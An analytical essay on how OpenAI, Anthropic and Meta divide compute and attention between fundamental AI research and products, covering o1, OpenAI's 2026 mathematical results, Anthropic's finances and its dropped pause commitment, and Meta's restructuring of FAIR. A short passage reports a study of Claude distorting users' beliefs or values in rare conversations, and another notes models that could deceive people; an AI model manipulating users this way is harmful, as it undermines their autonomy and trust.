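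Pachocki had expected OpenAI's first big success to be something closer to video generation. In that case, he thought, the company would have had to make trade-offs to keep its long-term research on text going. Instead, its most popular product, ChatGPT, used the same kind of model as its main research programme. Improving the language model also improved ChatGPT, so for a while the company did not have to choose between the product and the research.

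By early 2026 ChatGPT had 800 million users and investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Pachocki says that research and products had diverged by then. Most of his researchers were working on what would come after ChatGPT, while the company's product plans were mainly about ChatGPT itself. Coding tools were a secondary product, even though the researchers had different priorities. Anthropic reached that market earlier.

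By Pachocki's account, ChatGPT distorted OpenAI's choice of products more than its choice of research. He runs the research, so he has an obvious reason to see it that way. But Google made a similar mistake with coding at about the same time, and it also had a very popular consumer business.

### The code red of December 2025

In a Core Memory podcast interview published on 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, warned against getting caught up in competition (Chen, 2025, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*). He said a laboratory can always release a small update that puts it ahead for a few weeks, but discovering the next important method matters far more. He also said that OpenAI did not copy other laboratories' results.

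Two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he asked for a "surge" of work on the chatbot. According to AP, he wanted it to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to individual users.

The memo is good evidence that a rival's release could change OpenAI's plans overnight. It is weaker evidence that research suffered, because most of what Altman postponed was other products. Android Authority (2025) mentions advertising and shopping agents, and Bloomberg adds autonomous agents, which are perhaps closer to research. The main evidence that research lost out is how OpenAI divides its compute.

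### Who gets the compute

Chen and Pachocki review OpenAI's research projects every one or two months. Chen told Core Memory that they use a spreadsheet with about 300 entries, try to understand each one, and rank them. About 500 people worked in research at the time. The ranking largely determines who receives graphics processors, and Chen said people were very creative about making backroom deals to get them.

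Pachocki said that one of OpenAI's rules is to set aside a large share of compute for the methods it thinks will scale best, even when smaller projects could use it sooner, because a laboratory that gives everyone a little may never do the most important things properly. For other proposals, OpenAI asks whether it understands the method, whether the method will scale, and whether later work can build on it.

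By June 2026 the system had become more centralised. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, Chen (2026) said that OpenAI was concentrating on fewer bets, perhaps three to five in each part of the research organisation, and that its leadership was directing more of the compute. The main parts work on pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training (which shape how a finished model behaves). Managers also get a flexible pool of compute for ideas they believe in.

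In February 2026 the Financial Times described how employees experienced this, based on interviews with ten current and former staff. Researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often had their requests refused, or received too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because their work seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. A former senior employee said that anyone outside the main bets "always felt like a second-class citizen". One person said OpenAI had ended other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

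Chen rejected this description. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that researchers had started hundreds of projects with aims beyond any single product.

Both sides may be telling the truth, because the employees complained mainly about how OpenAI divided its research compute, while Chen's reply was about the total. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and spends 60 on research, 57 of them on language models. Its research chief can correctly say that research gets most of the compute, and a robotics researcher there can correctly say that almost none is available for their work.

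The claim that OpenAI now does less fundamental research than it used to is easy to confuse with the claim that it does plenty, but nearly all of it on one approach. Products could cause either situation, but each claim needs different evidence.

Sora and DALL-E don't fit either claim neatly because they were products as well as research projects. Diverting resources from them to improve ChatGPT partly meant favouring one product over another. OpenAI later cut Sora, a decision that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman discussed in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*.

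Some of the departures point to a different problem. Studies of a product's harms can embarrass the company that sells it, which gives managers a reason to neglect them that does not apply to research on, say, robots. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested on leaving that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, left for Anthropic. Two people told the Financial Times that she had been given the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the heads of ethics and of safety systems had also left. People leave for many reasons, and departures alone cannot show how much of this research continues.

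### o1, a research project that survived ChatGPT

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is the best evidence that ChatGPT did not push out fundamental research. Earlier models began answering straight away, whereas o1 first writes out a long chain of reasoning, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, and its answers improve when it has more time to reason. It came out of a project known inside the company first as Q-Star and then as Strawberry.

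Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI had committed itself to this idea more than two years earlier, so by late 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's launch. The bet was unpopular because pre-training and the methods for turning pre-trained models into helpful chatbots were working very well. Chen recalled colleagues asking why they should do anything else when they had "a machine that works". James March predicted this kind of resistance in successful organisations. Chen credits Pachocki, Sutskever and others with pushing the project through, and says it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind it.

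OpenAI made an important discovery with o1 while running one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Rivals matched o1 within months, but most of them then adopted the same general method, which suggests that it was more than a minor improvement. The project also had two unusual advantages: its supporters included the people who ran the research, and it built on OpenAI's existing language models. Its success is therefore little evidence of how a project without either advantage would have done.

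### The mathematics of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI kept developing this method after o1. In July 2025 an experimental model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that a small team led by Alexander Wei built the model and that OpenAI had no plans to release it for months. Jerry Tworek, who led the work on reasoning models, said that OpenAI had used the same reinforcement learning system for this research model and for ChatGPT agent, a product it launched that week.

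The following May, an internal model solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid does a little better. Its number of pairs grows like n raised to a power slightly above 1, but the power approaches 1 as n increases. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the power above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows.

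The model found arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the amount can be 0.014. Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more pairs at the right distance. OpenAI (2026) said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

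Larger results followed. In September OpenAI published an internal system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean.

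On 4 December OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed spaces that can be stretched continuously into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but only by creating a crease somewhere. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* reports that there are six papers totalling about 465 pages, and that the Lean proof reaches the main result by a different route from the paper it accompanies.

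A company that had given up research for its chatbot would be unlikely to produce these results. Few people are likely to subscribe to ChatGPT to learn about four-dimensional spheres, though the publicity from a famous theorem may help sell subscriptions. OpenAI also has a more direct use for mathematics. Pachocki says it was for years the main measure of progress on reasoning, because problems can be made arbitrarily hard and still have answers that are definitely right or wrong.

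The theorems are better evidence of what OpenAI's models can do than of how many new ideas its researchers have about AI. Some of the progress came from using a lot of compute. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*, up to 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes at once for about 88 hours. This cost millions of dollars, roughly 1,000 times what OpenAI had spent on earlier mathematical results.

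How the Navier–Stokes project started also fits poorly with Chen's advice to ignore competitors. OpenAI had begun training a new model in late August. A few days later its researchers saw online rumours that a rival had solved Millennium problems, so they set the model to work on all six open problems. When Navier–Stokes looked promising, they moved their compute to it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpoge of Anthropic, complained that OpenAI had taken up the problem only after word of their research spread, and had used the same unusual approach. OpenAI's researchers denied having had access to the pair's work.

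Whoever deserves the credit, OpenAI chose the moment opportunistically but still did original mathematics. It could do so in a few days because it had spent years building general reasoning models. The episode is a good reason not to treat quick reactions and fundamental research as opposites.

### Jerry Tworek and the dispute over continual learning

Even if research at OpenAI did not shrink, it may have become narrower. The clearest case is the departure of Jerry Tworek, who joined in 2019, worked on GPT-4 and OpenAI's first coding models, and was in the core group behind o1. He left in January 2026 to explore what he called "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

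Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from experience without forgetting what it already knows. Training sets a language model's parameters, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. If the model fails at a task, it can use that failure while the record of it remains in its context, but its parameters do not change. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* quotes Tworek as saying that there is no very good way for a model to update its knowledge after a failure. He would not call a system AGI unless it could work its way out of difficulties.

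He once believed that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead straight to AGI, but he no longer thinks it is enough. He also wants to look for alternatives to the Transformer, which the industry has been scaling for about six years.

Tworek blames pressures other than ChatGPT too. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he says that all the big laboratories are improving the same technology and selling products that most users can't tell apart. They must constantly look strong to keep users and justify their spending on processors. He adds that teams with fixed responsibilities struggle to work together on projects that cross those boundaries, and that very high salaries make researchers cautious because they have a lot to lose if a risky project fails.

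According to people close to Tworek, OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more compute and staff, and he ended up in a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute told the Financial Times that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing language models were more promising. That makes it a disagreement between two scientists about how to reach AGI, and Pachocki had the authority to settle it.

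In April, Pachocki agreed that continual learning is essential but said OpenAI had been working on it all along. GPT-3 attracted attention partly because it could learn in context, which means picking up a new task from instructions and examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Pachocki sees reinforcement learning as a way to teach models to do this better. He expects that more ideas will be needed, but that scale alone will bring a lot of improvement. In June, Chen was also unsure that continual learning needed a separate breakthrough. He noted that coding tools already compress their notes when the text gets too long, which avoids some of the heavy computation needed to process very long texts directly.

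Pachocki and Tworek disagree about whether good notes are enough. A person with a perfect diary but no ability to form lasting skills could do a great deal, and would still have to reread the diary every morning. The Navier–Stokes result gives Pachocki's side some support, because thousands of agents worked on an extremely hard problem for days by passing messages to one another. Tworek's remarks in January had suggested less persistence than that. But the result does not show that the agents would have been better at the next problem for having done this work, which is what continual learning is meant to achieve.

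Even if Pachocki is right about the science, OpenAI's way of choosing projects has a weakness. He asks whether a new method will scale, but researchers usually need a fair amount of compute to find out. If the Financial Times' sources are right that people outside the main programme often received too little compute to test their ideas, some proposals could never have passed this test. o1 avoided the problem because powerful people believed in it before the evidence was available. Tworek, who had helped to build o1, could not get the same support for his next idea.

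There is still a reasonable case for concentrating on one programme, because compute is limited, most unusual ideas fail, and OpenAI's main programme has repeatedly produced striking results. Tworek himself admires Anthropic for achieving so much with a smaller team and less compute, which he attributes partly to its focus. OpenAI's research had also begun to narrow before ChatGPT's release, when it turned to scaling and closed its robotics team. ChatGPT probably made the narrowing harder to reverse, because a laboratory has much more to lose by moving its best researchers to another kind of model once hundreds of millions of people depend on the existing one.

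OpenAI's leaders have a further reason to stay on course because they expect AI to take over much of the research. Pachocki said in April that the company still aimed to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He used to think a research organisation should avoid worrying too much about the immediate quality of its models. Now that the models do so much of the work, he thinks a better model speeds up everything else. Chen said in June that little time was left for big new bets before models could sustain research by themselves.

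If they are right, OpenAI can leave the ideas it has turned down for its automated researchers to try later, perhaps very cheaply. But a researcher has to learn from failed experiments over months and years. If Tworek is right that current models lack a good way to do that, OpenAI may need the work it refused to fund before it can build those automated researchers.

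## Anthropic: a later entrant that concentrated on language models and coding

Anthropic began with the narrow programme that OpenAI had taken years to reach, and which Anthropic's founders had helped to create. In 2019, several of them worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much models improve as they are scaled up. The same team then led the work on GPT-3. Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, now its chief executive and president.

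Anthropic's founders cited concerns about governance when they left OpenAI, according to Scripps News. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not the reason for leaving, and that it is more productive to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to keep arguing with someone else's. Both accounts suggest that the founders disagreed with OpenAI about how to run a laboratory, not about which technology would work.

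### The argument for building frontier models

*Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives Anthropic's reasons for existing. The company expected more compute to keep making AI more capable, perhaps until it matched people at most intellectual tasks. It also thought nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well.

Anthropic believed that safety research had to be experimental and that many of the experiments needed large models. Some dangers, such as a model that can deceive people, may appear only in systems near human level. Some proposed remedies also need capable models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and a weak model does this badly. Safety researchers therefore needed an organisation that could work with the largest models and would put safety first.

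Anthropic admitted that safety research on frontier models involved a difficult trade-off, because it might hasten the release of dangerous technology. But the company thought too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all have enormous incentives to go faster, and that Anthropic had not explained why they would resist. He said it had also not explained how its actions would affect other laboratories, or why those laboratories would pay attention to its safety work.

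There is now some evidence of how Anthropic has affected other laboratories. Competition from Anthropic's coding agents helped push Google into a rapid series of Gemini releases in autumn 2026. Google would have felt some of this pressure anyway, because OpenAI was selling similar agents, but another strong competitor is unlikely to have slowed it down. However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also copied one of Anthropic's safety measures, both publishing frameworks for managing catastrophic risks within about eight months of Anthropic's first one.

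The founding argument also does not justify everything Anthropic now does. A laboratory that wants to study dangerous behaviour in advanced models has to be near the frontier, though not first. But Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports.

### Holding Claude back, then selling it to businesses

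Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company released Claude publicly in early 2023, when it was no longer so far ahead of the models already available to the public.

Anthropic might have had the first popular chatbot if it had released one in 2022. Its decision to hold back is the clearest case of the company giving up a commercial opportunity for its stated reasons, though this was much easier then than it would be today, because Anthropic had no large customer base to lose.

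Anthropic also kept most of its research on making models more capable unpublished, to avoid speeding up the field. DeepMind later held back papers mainly to protect its competitive position. Outsiders learn equally little in both cases, and Anthropic's secrecy now also protects a large business.

While OpenAI won the mass market for chatbots, Anthropic sold mainly to companies, which pay based on how much they use its models. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026*, a Greek version of a Reuters report from October 2025, says businesses provided about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers.

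Individual users matter partly because they bring in their employers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the prospectus's description of them as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people try Claude on their own and then press for it at work.

Anthropic has few product lines. Besides Claude itself, it sells Claude Code for programmers, Claude Cowork for office work and Claude Science for researchers. They all use the same family of language models, so an improvement to the models improves every product. Anthropic has therefore had less reason for the kind of competition that OpenAI's staff described between their text, image and video teams.

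### Where the coding bet came from

Anthropic had a research reason to care about code well before it had a coding product. In the 2023 essay, it observed that code models were already making AI researchers more productive and suggested that AI could speed up its own development this way. Programs also suit reinforcement learning because a computer can run them and check whether they work. OpenAI concentrated on mathematics for much the same reason, but companies pay far more for software than for mathematical results.

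Customer demand also gave Anthropic a reason to concentrate on coding. Its models helped coding start-ups such as Cursor grow, which showed how much programmers would pay for AI coding tools. Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025, and by October the tool was earning nearly $1 billion a year at its current rate. Any company with such sales would put more people and compute into coding, whatever its founders had believed in 2023.

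The dates suggest that Anthropic first became interested in code because of its researchers' judgement, and that sales explain much of its later investment. The two motives are hard to separate further because researchers and customers wanted the same thing. A better test would be how Anthropic responds to a profitable market that its researchers think unimportant, or to a promising line of research that customers ignore.

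Pachocki said that ChatGPT had drawn OpenAI's products away from its research, but coding has kept Anthropic's research and products close together. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, so the company uses its own product heavily. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI helped with the research.

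In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails. The idea began as a research observation, and Anthropic is now pitching it to investors.

### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier, according to its amended securities filing of 2 November. Rijo (2026) examines the filing in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

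The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

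Despite the loss, Anthropic took in more from Claude than it spent on running it. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, it received $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers.

Anthropic's future bills are much larger. By the November filing, it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that this total excludes another $150–175 billion that the company may have to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts.

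| Anthropic's position in late 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| A year's revenue at the third-quarter rate | 68 |
| Commitments due within 12 months | 70 |
| Average yearly cost of its five largest compute deals, once delivered | 103 |
| Cash and short-term investments in September, plus money raised in November | 237 |

The cash figure in the table is the sum of the $131.8 billion that Anthropic held at the end of September, about $79.4 billion from its stock-market listing, and $26 billion from a private share sale. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the $131.8 billion and $26 billion figures. Tom's Hardware calculated the cost of the five deals.

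Anthropic can therefore pay its bills for the next year or two even if its business goes badly. Paying them will get harder later, when more of the data centres are ready and the payments rise.

### What the commitments do to the freedom to slow down

If Anthropic stopped training new models for six months because it thought them unsafe, its finances might improve at first. The company has more demand than it can serve, so it could use the idle chips to run existing models for customers.

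Anthropic would run into trouble when rivals released better models. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Two of them account for about a fifth of revenue, according to The New Republic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter.

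This last figure somewhat overstates the danger, because many customers switch to Anthropic's newest model and would have kept paying for the old one if nothing newer existed. If Anthropic alone paused, though, those customers could switch to newer models from OpenAI or Google.

Anthropic has less room to shrink and wait than a company with few fixed costs, because it would still owe most of the money it has committed. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian article citing Reuters, reports that about 80 per cent of the commitments in the October prospectus are unavoidable. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A pause by every leading laboratory would cost it much less than a pause on its own, because its customers would have no better supplier to switch to.

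Anthropic could change the direction of its research more easily than it could slow down. The same chips can train many kinds of neural network, and Anthropic uses several types of chip from several suppliers, including SpaceX, the owner of its rival xAI. But if someone found a method that needed far less compute, Anthropic would still be paying for capacity that a rival with smaller commitments had never ordered.

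Ordinary shareholders have little power to make Anthropic's founders pursue faster growth. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, while a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. The company must still meet its contractual obligations. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than one designed for AI safety.

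### The safety policy loses its pause commitment

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. If Anthropic's models reached a level before its protections were ready, the company would pause development.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version dropped the pledge to pause. TIME reported that the policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

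Anthropic explained its decision to drop the pause commitment partly by pointing to competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the argument in the new policy that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

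This is the founding argument again, now used as a reason not to stop. It has some force, because a pause by one of several evenly matched laboratories would probably slow progress at the frontier very little. But a laboratory will nearly always have a competitor to point to, and if a careless rival is enough to justify continuing, the argument applies however dangerous the models are.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable. He credited the company for saying so openly before a particular release forced it to.

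Holden Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that he and others who promoted such policies had hoped that governments would treat them as a minimum for regulation, and that companies would agree more about the risks. A substantial voluntary pause, he said, had not been a core goal. However, a critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the old policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

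Both could be right about what they remember. Karnofsky described what the policy's supporters hoped to achieve, while the critic described what employees said Anthropic had promised. A company can promise to pause while hoping it never has to. But outsiders relied on the promise, which was valuable mainly because it would apply when a pause was expensive.

In the 2 November filing, Anthropic warned that it might be about to meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and on 10 November it said that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. Under the new version of the policy, meeting the definition triggers extra safety rules but no longer triggers an automatic halt.

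By then staff were also asking for restraint. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but would accept the rest of the proposal only if the whole industry did. It also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful rivals.

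On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei sounded much firmer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to pace both training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident the systems were safe. He said neither business nor political pressure would change this.

His promise is consistent with the prospectus if he meant thorough checks before each training run or release, which might take weeks. If he meant a long halt while rivals continued, he was restoring something close to the commitment that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. He gave no threshold by which an outsider could judge whether the company had kept the promise, so the written policy is the better guide to what it will do.

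### Whether safety research kept its place

Anthropic has continued to publish serious safety research while growing very quickly. Much of it concerns interpretability, the study of what the calculations inside a model represent and how they lead to its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced some of these calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented possible rhyming words before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed its representation of "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

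In January 2026 Sharma, McCain and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for cases where the model might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate the worrying conversations more highly than others. Training a model simply to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Anthropic published this finding, although a business might prefer not to.

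Papers show that Anthropic's safety research continues, but not whether it has kept its share of staff and compute. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and customers. Anthropic's staff grew by about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026, reaching roughly 5,300, so its safety teams could have grown considerably and still become a smaller part of the company.

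Some safety research is also easier to protect from commercial pressure than the rest. Anthropic has always said that methods for making models helpful and honest can be commercially valuable, and customers will pay for a model that follows instructions reliably. But research that uncovers a serious flaw just before a release costs the company money. The budget for that kind of research would probably shrink first under commercial pressure, and a single figure for all safety spending would not show the cut.

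Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the January study and head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. His public letter was mostly about wider dangers, but according to Scripps News, he also suggested that it had been hard to make sure the organisation's principles guided what it did. Later that year another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices.

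Two resignations from a company of this size are weak evidence of how many people agree, and Anthropic was also attracting researchers at the time, including John Jumper from DeepMind and Andrea Vallone from OpenAI's safety staff. Coxon's case is harder to dismiss because, as Curi reports, several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. They had no new employer to please, and they risked losing their jobs and probably valuable shares.

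## Meta: replacing an academic-style laboratory with a model-building team

Unlike Anthropic's researchers, who concentrated on one kind of model from the start, Meta's spent years working on almost anything that interested them. Mark Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded their laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR, since renamed Fundamental AI Research), in 2013. In 2025, after a disappointing language model, Zuckerberg assembled a new team around people from rival laboratories. Eighteen months later, LeCun had left and Meta had a model in second place on an independent ranking.

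### FAIR and its uneasy place in the company

LeCun was already famous when he joined. In the late 1980s he developed convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. Smith (2025) writes in *The rise of Yann LeCun* that machines using LeCun's handwriting reader at one point processed 10 to 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States.

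FAIR worked much like a university department with a very large budget. It published its research and let staff largely choose their own topics. A former researcher said you could pitch a project in robotics, computer vision or speech recognition to your manager "and just do it" (Goldman, 2025, *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*). William Falcon, who did part of his doctorate there, compared the job to a professor's, with better pay and much more compute.

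The field benefited greatly from this. FAIR created PyTorch, a free software library for building and training neural networks that became a standard tool in AI research. In February 2023, FAIR also began releasing Llama, a family of language models. Llama was open-weight, meaning that outsiders could download its trained parameters and run the model themselves.

Meta benefited less predictably. FAIR's work helped Facebook tag friends in photographs and find hate speech, but its researchers chose topics for their scientific interest, and other people decided what went into the products. A good result might not fit any Meta product, and competitors could read about a useful one at the same time as Meta's engineers.

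Meta also repeatedly moved the laboratory within the company. In 2022 it put FAIR into Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, and many researchers left. When ChatGPT came out that November, Meta suddenly needed people who understood language models. It still had some at FAIR, which released the first Llama model within three months.

The Information, cited by Goldman, reported that Llama's developers had fought over compute with another Meta team, whose rival model the company eventually abandoned. Despite Llama's success, more than half of its 14 authors left within six months, and two of them founded the French start-up Mistral AI. The American Bazaar counted only three still at Meta in 2025.

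FAIR also developed Llama 2, but Meta then gave the Llama series to a new product group called GenAI. In January 2024, Meta combined FAIR and GenAI into one organisation. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR received less compute than the product teams. Meta would neither confirm nor deny this. LeCun was more positive, saying that FAIR could go back to long-term research now that GenAI was building products.

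### Llama 4

GenAI released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its larger model, Maverick, scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o on standard tests and a few points behind DeepSeek's V3, but had trouble with long texts. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) also describes a dispute over LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version of Maverick that it had tuned to please voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and the standard version later ranked 32nd.

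A ranking like that is a rough guide, since it placed some old models above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet. But Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama 4 too, and began looking for someone to restart the work.

Llama 4's disappointing performance is poor evidence against research-led laboratories, because FAIR had little part in building it. Meta had already moved its language models to a product-focused group, which developed Llama 4. Meta had also lost most of the people who built the first Llama, which probably made the model worse.

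### The $14.3 billion restart

Zuckerberg's first step was to phone Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarises a podcast on which Zuckerberg recalled that Wang followed the call with a long memo. The memo's first two principles were that Meta needed a few exceptional people rather than a large staff, and that it should be willing to start from scratch.

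In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, according to *Life After Llama*, and made Wang its chief AI officer. He ran a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, named after AI that would far exceed human abilities. He was 28, and his experience was in building a company rather than in research, so Meta also needed scientists.

Zuckerberg approached many candidates personally. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, reports that some received offers said to exceed $100 million, usually spread over several years. But Fortune (2025) quoted an investor who knew of three candidates who had chosen OpenAI or Anthropic instead. According to Neowin's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs from FAIR and other AI divisions*, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, threatened to leave within days of arriving and stayed after Meta made him chief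 scientist.

In August Wang divided the organisation into four:

- TBD Lab, a small group that trains the large models
- FAIR, which develops ideas that the large models might later use
- a group for products and applied research
- a group for infrastructure

The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* describes how LeCun, a scientist with nearly twelve years at Meta, was placed under a newcomer. He had previously reported to Meta's chief product officer, so the researchers had not been independent of the product side for some time. FAIR's new job was a bigger change. Its researchers could still explore, but Meta now had a particular use in mind for their findings.

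In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and other AI groups but spared TBD Lab. LeCun's plan to leave became public the following month.

### LeCun's objection, and Meta's reasons

LeCun had both a personal and a scientific reason to dislike the new direction. He has long argued that language models will never reason and plan as well as people. To plan, a system has to predict the results of different actions, and he thinks it should learn to do this from video and spatial data as well as text. A language model can produce the statement that a glass breaks when it falls off a table, because many people have written that it does. What LeCun calls a world model would predict the fall from the position of the glass and the force of the push. He has said such systems may take about a decade to mature.

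His claim about reasoning has held up poorly. Reasoning models developed from the language models he doubted produced the Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's other mathematical results of 2026, which required very long chains of argument. But a proof consists of symbols, so these results are much weaker evidence about whether such models can learn to act in the physical world as efficiently as an animal does.

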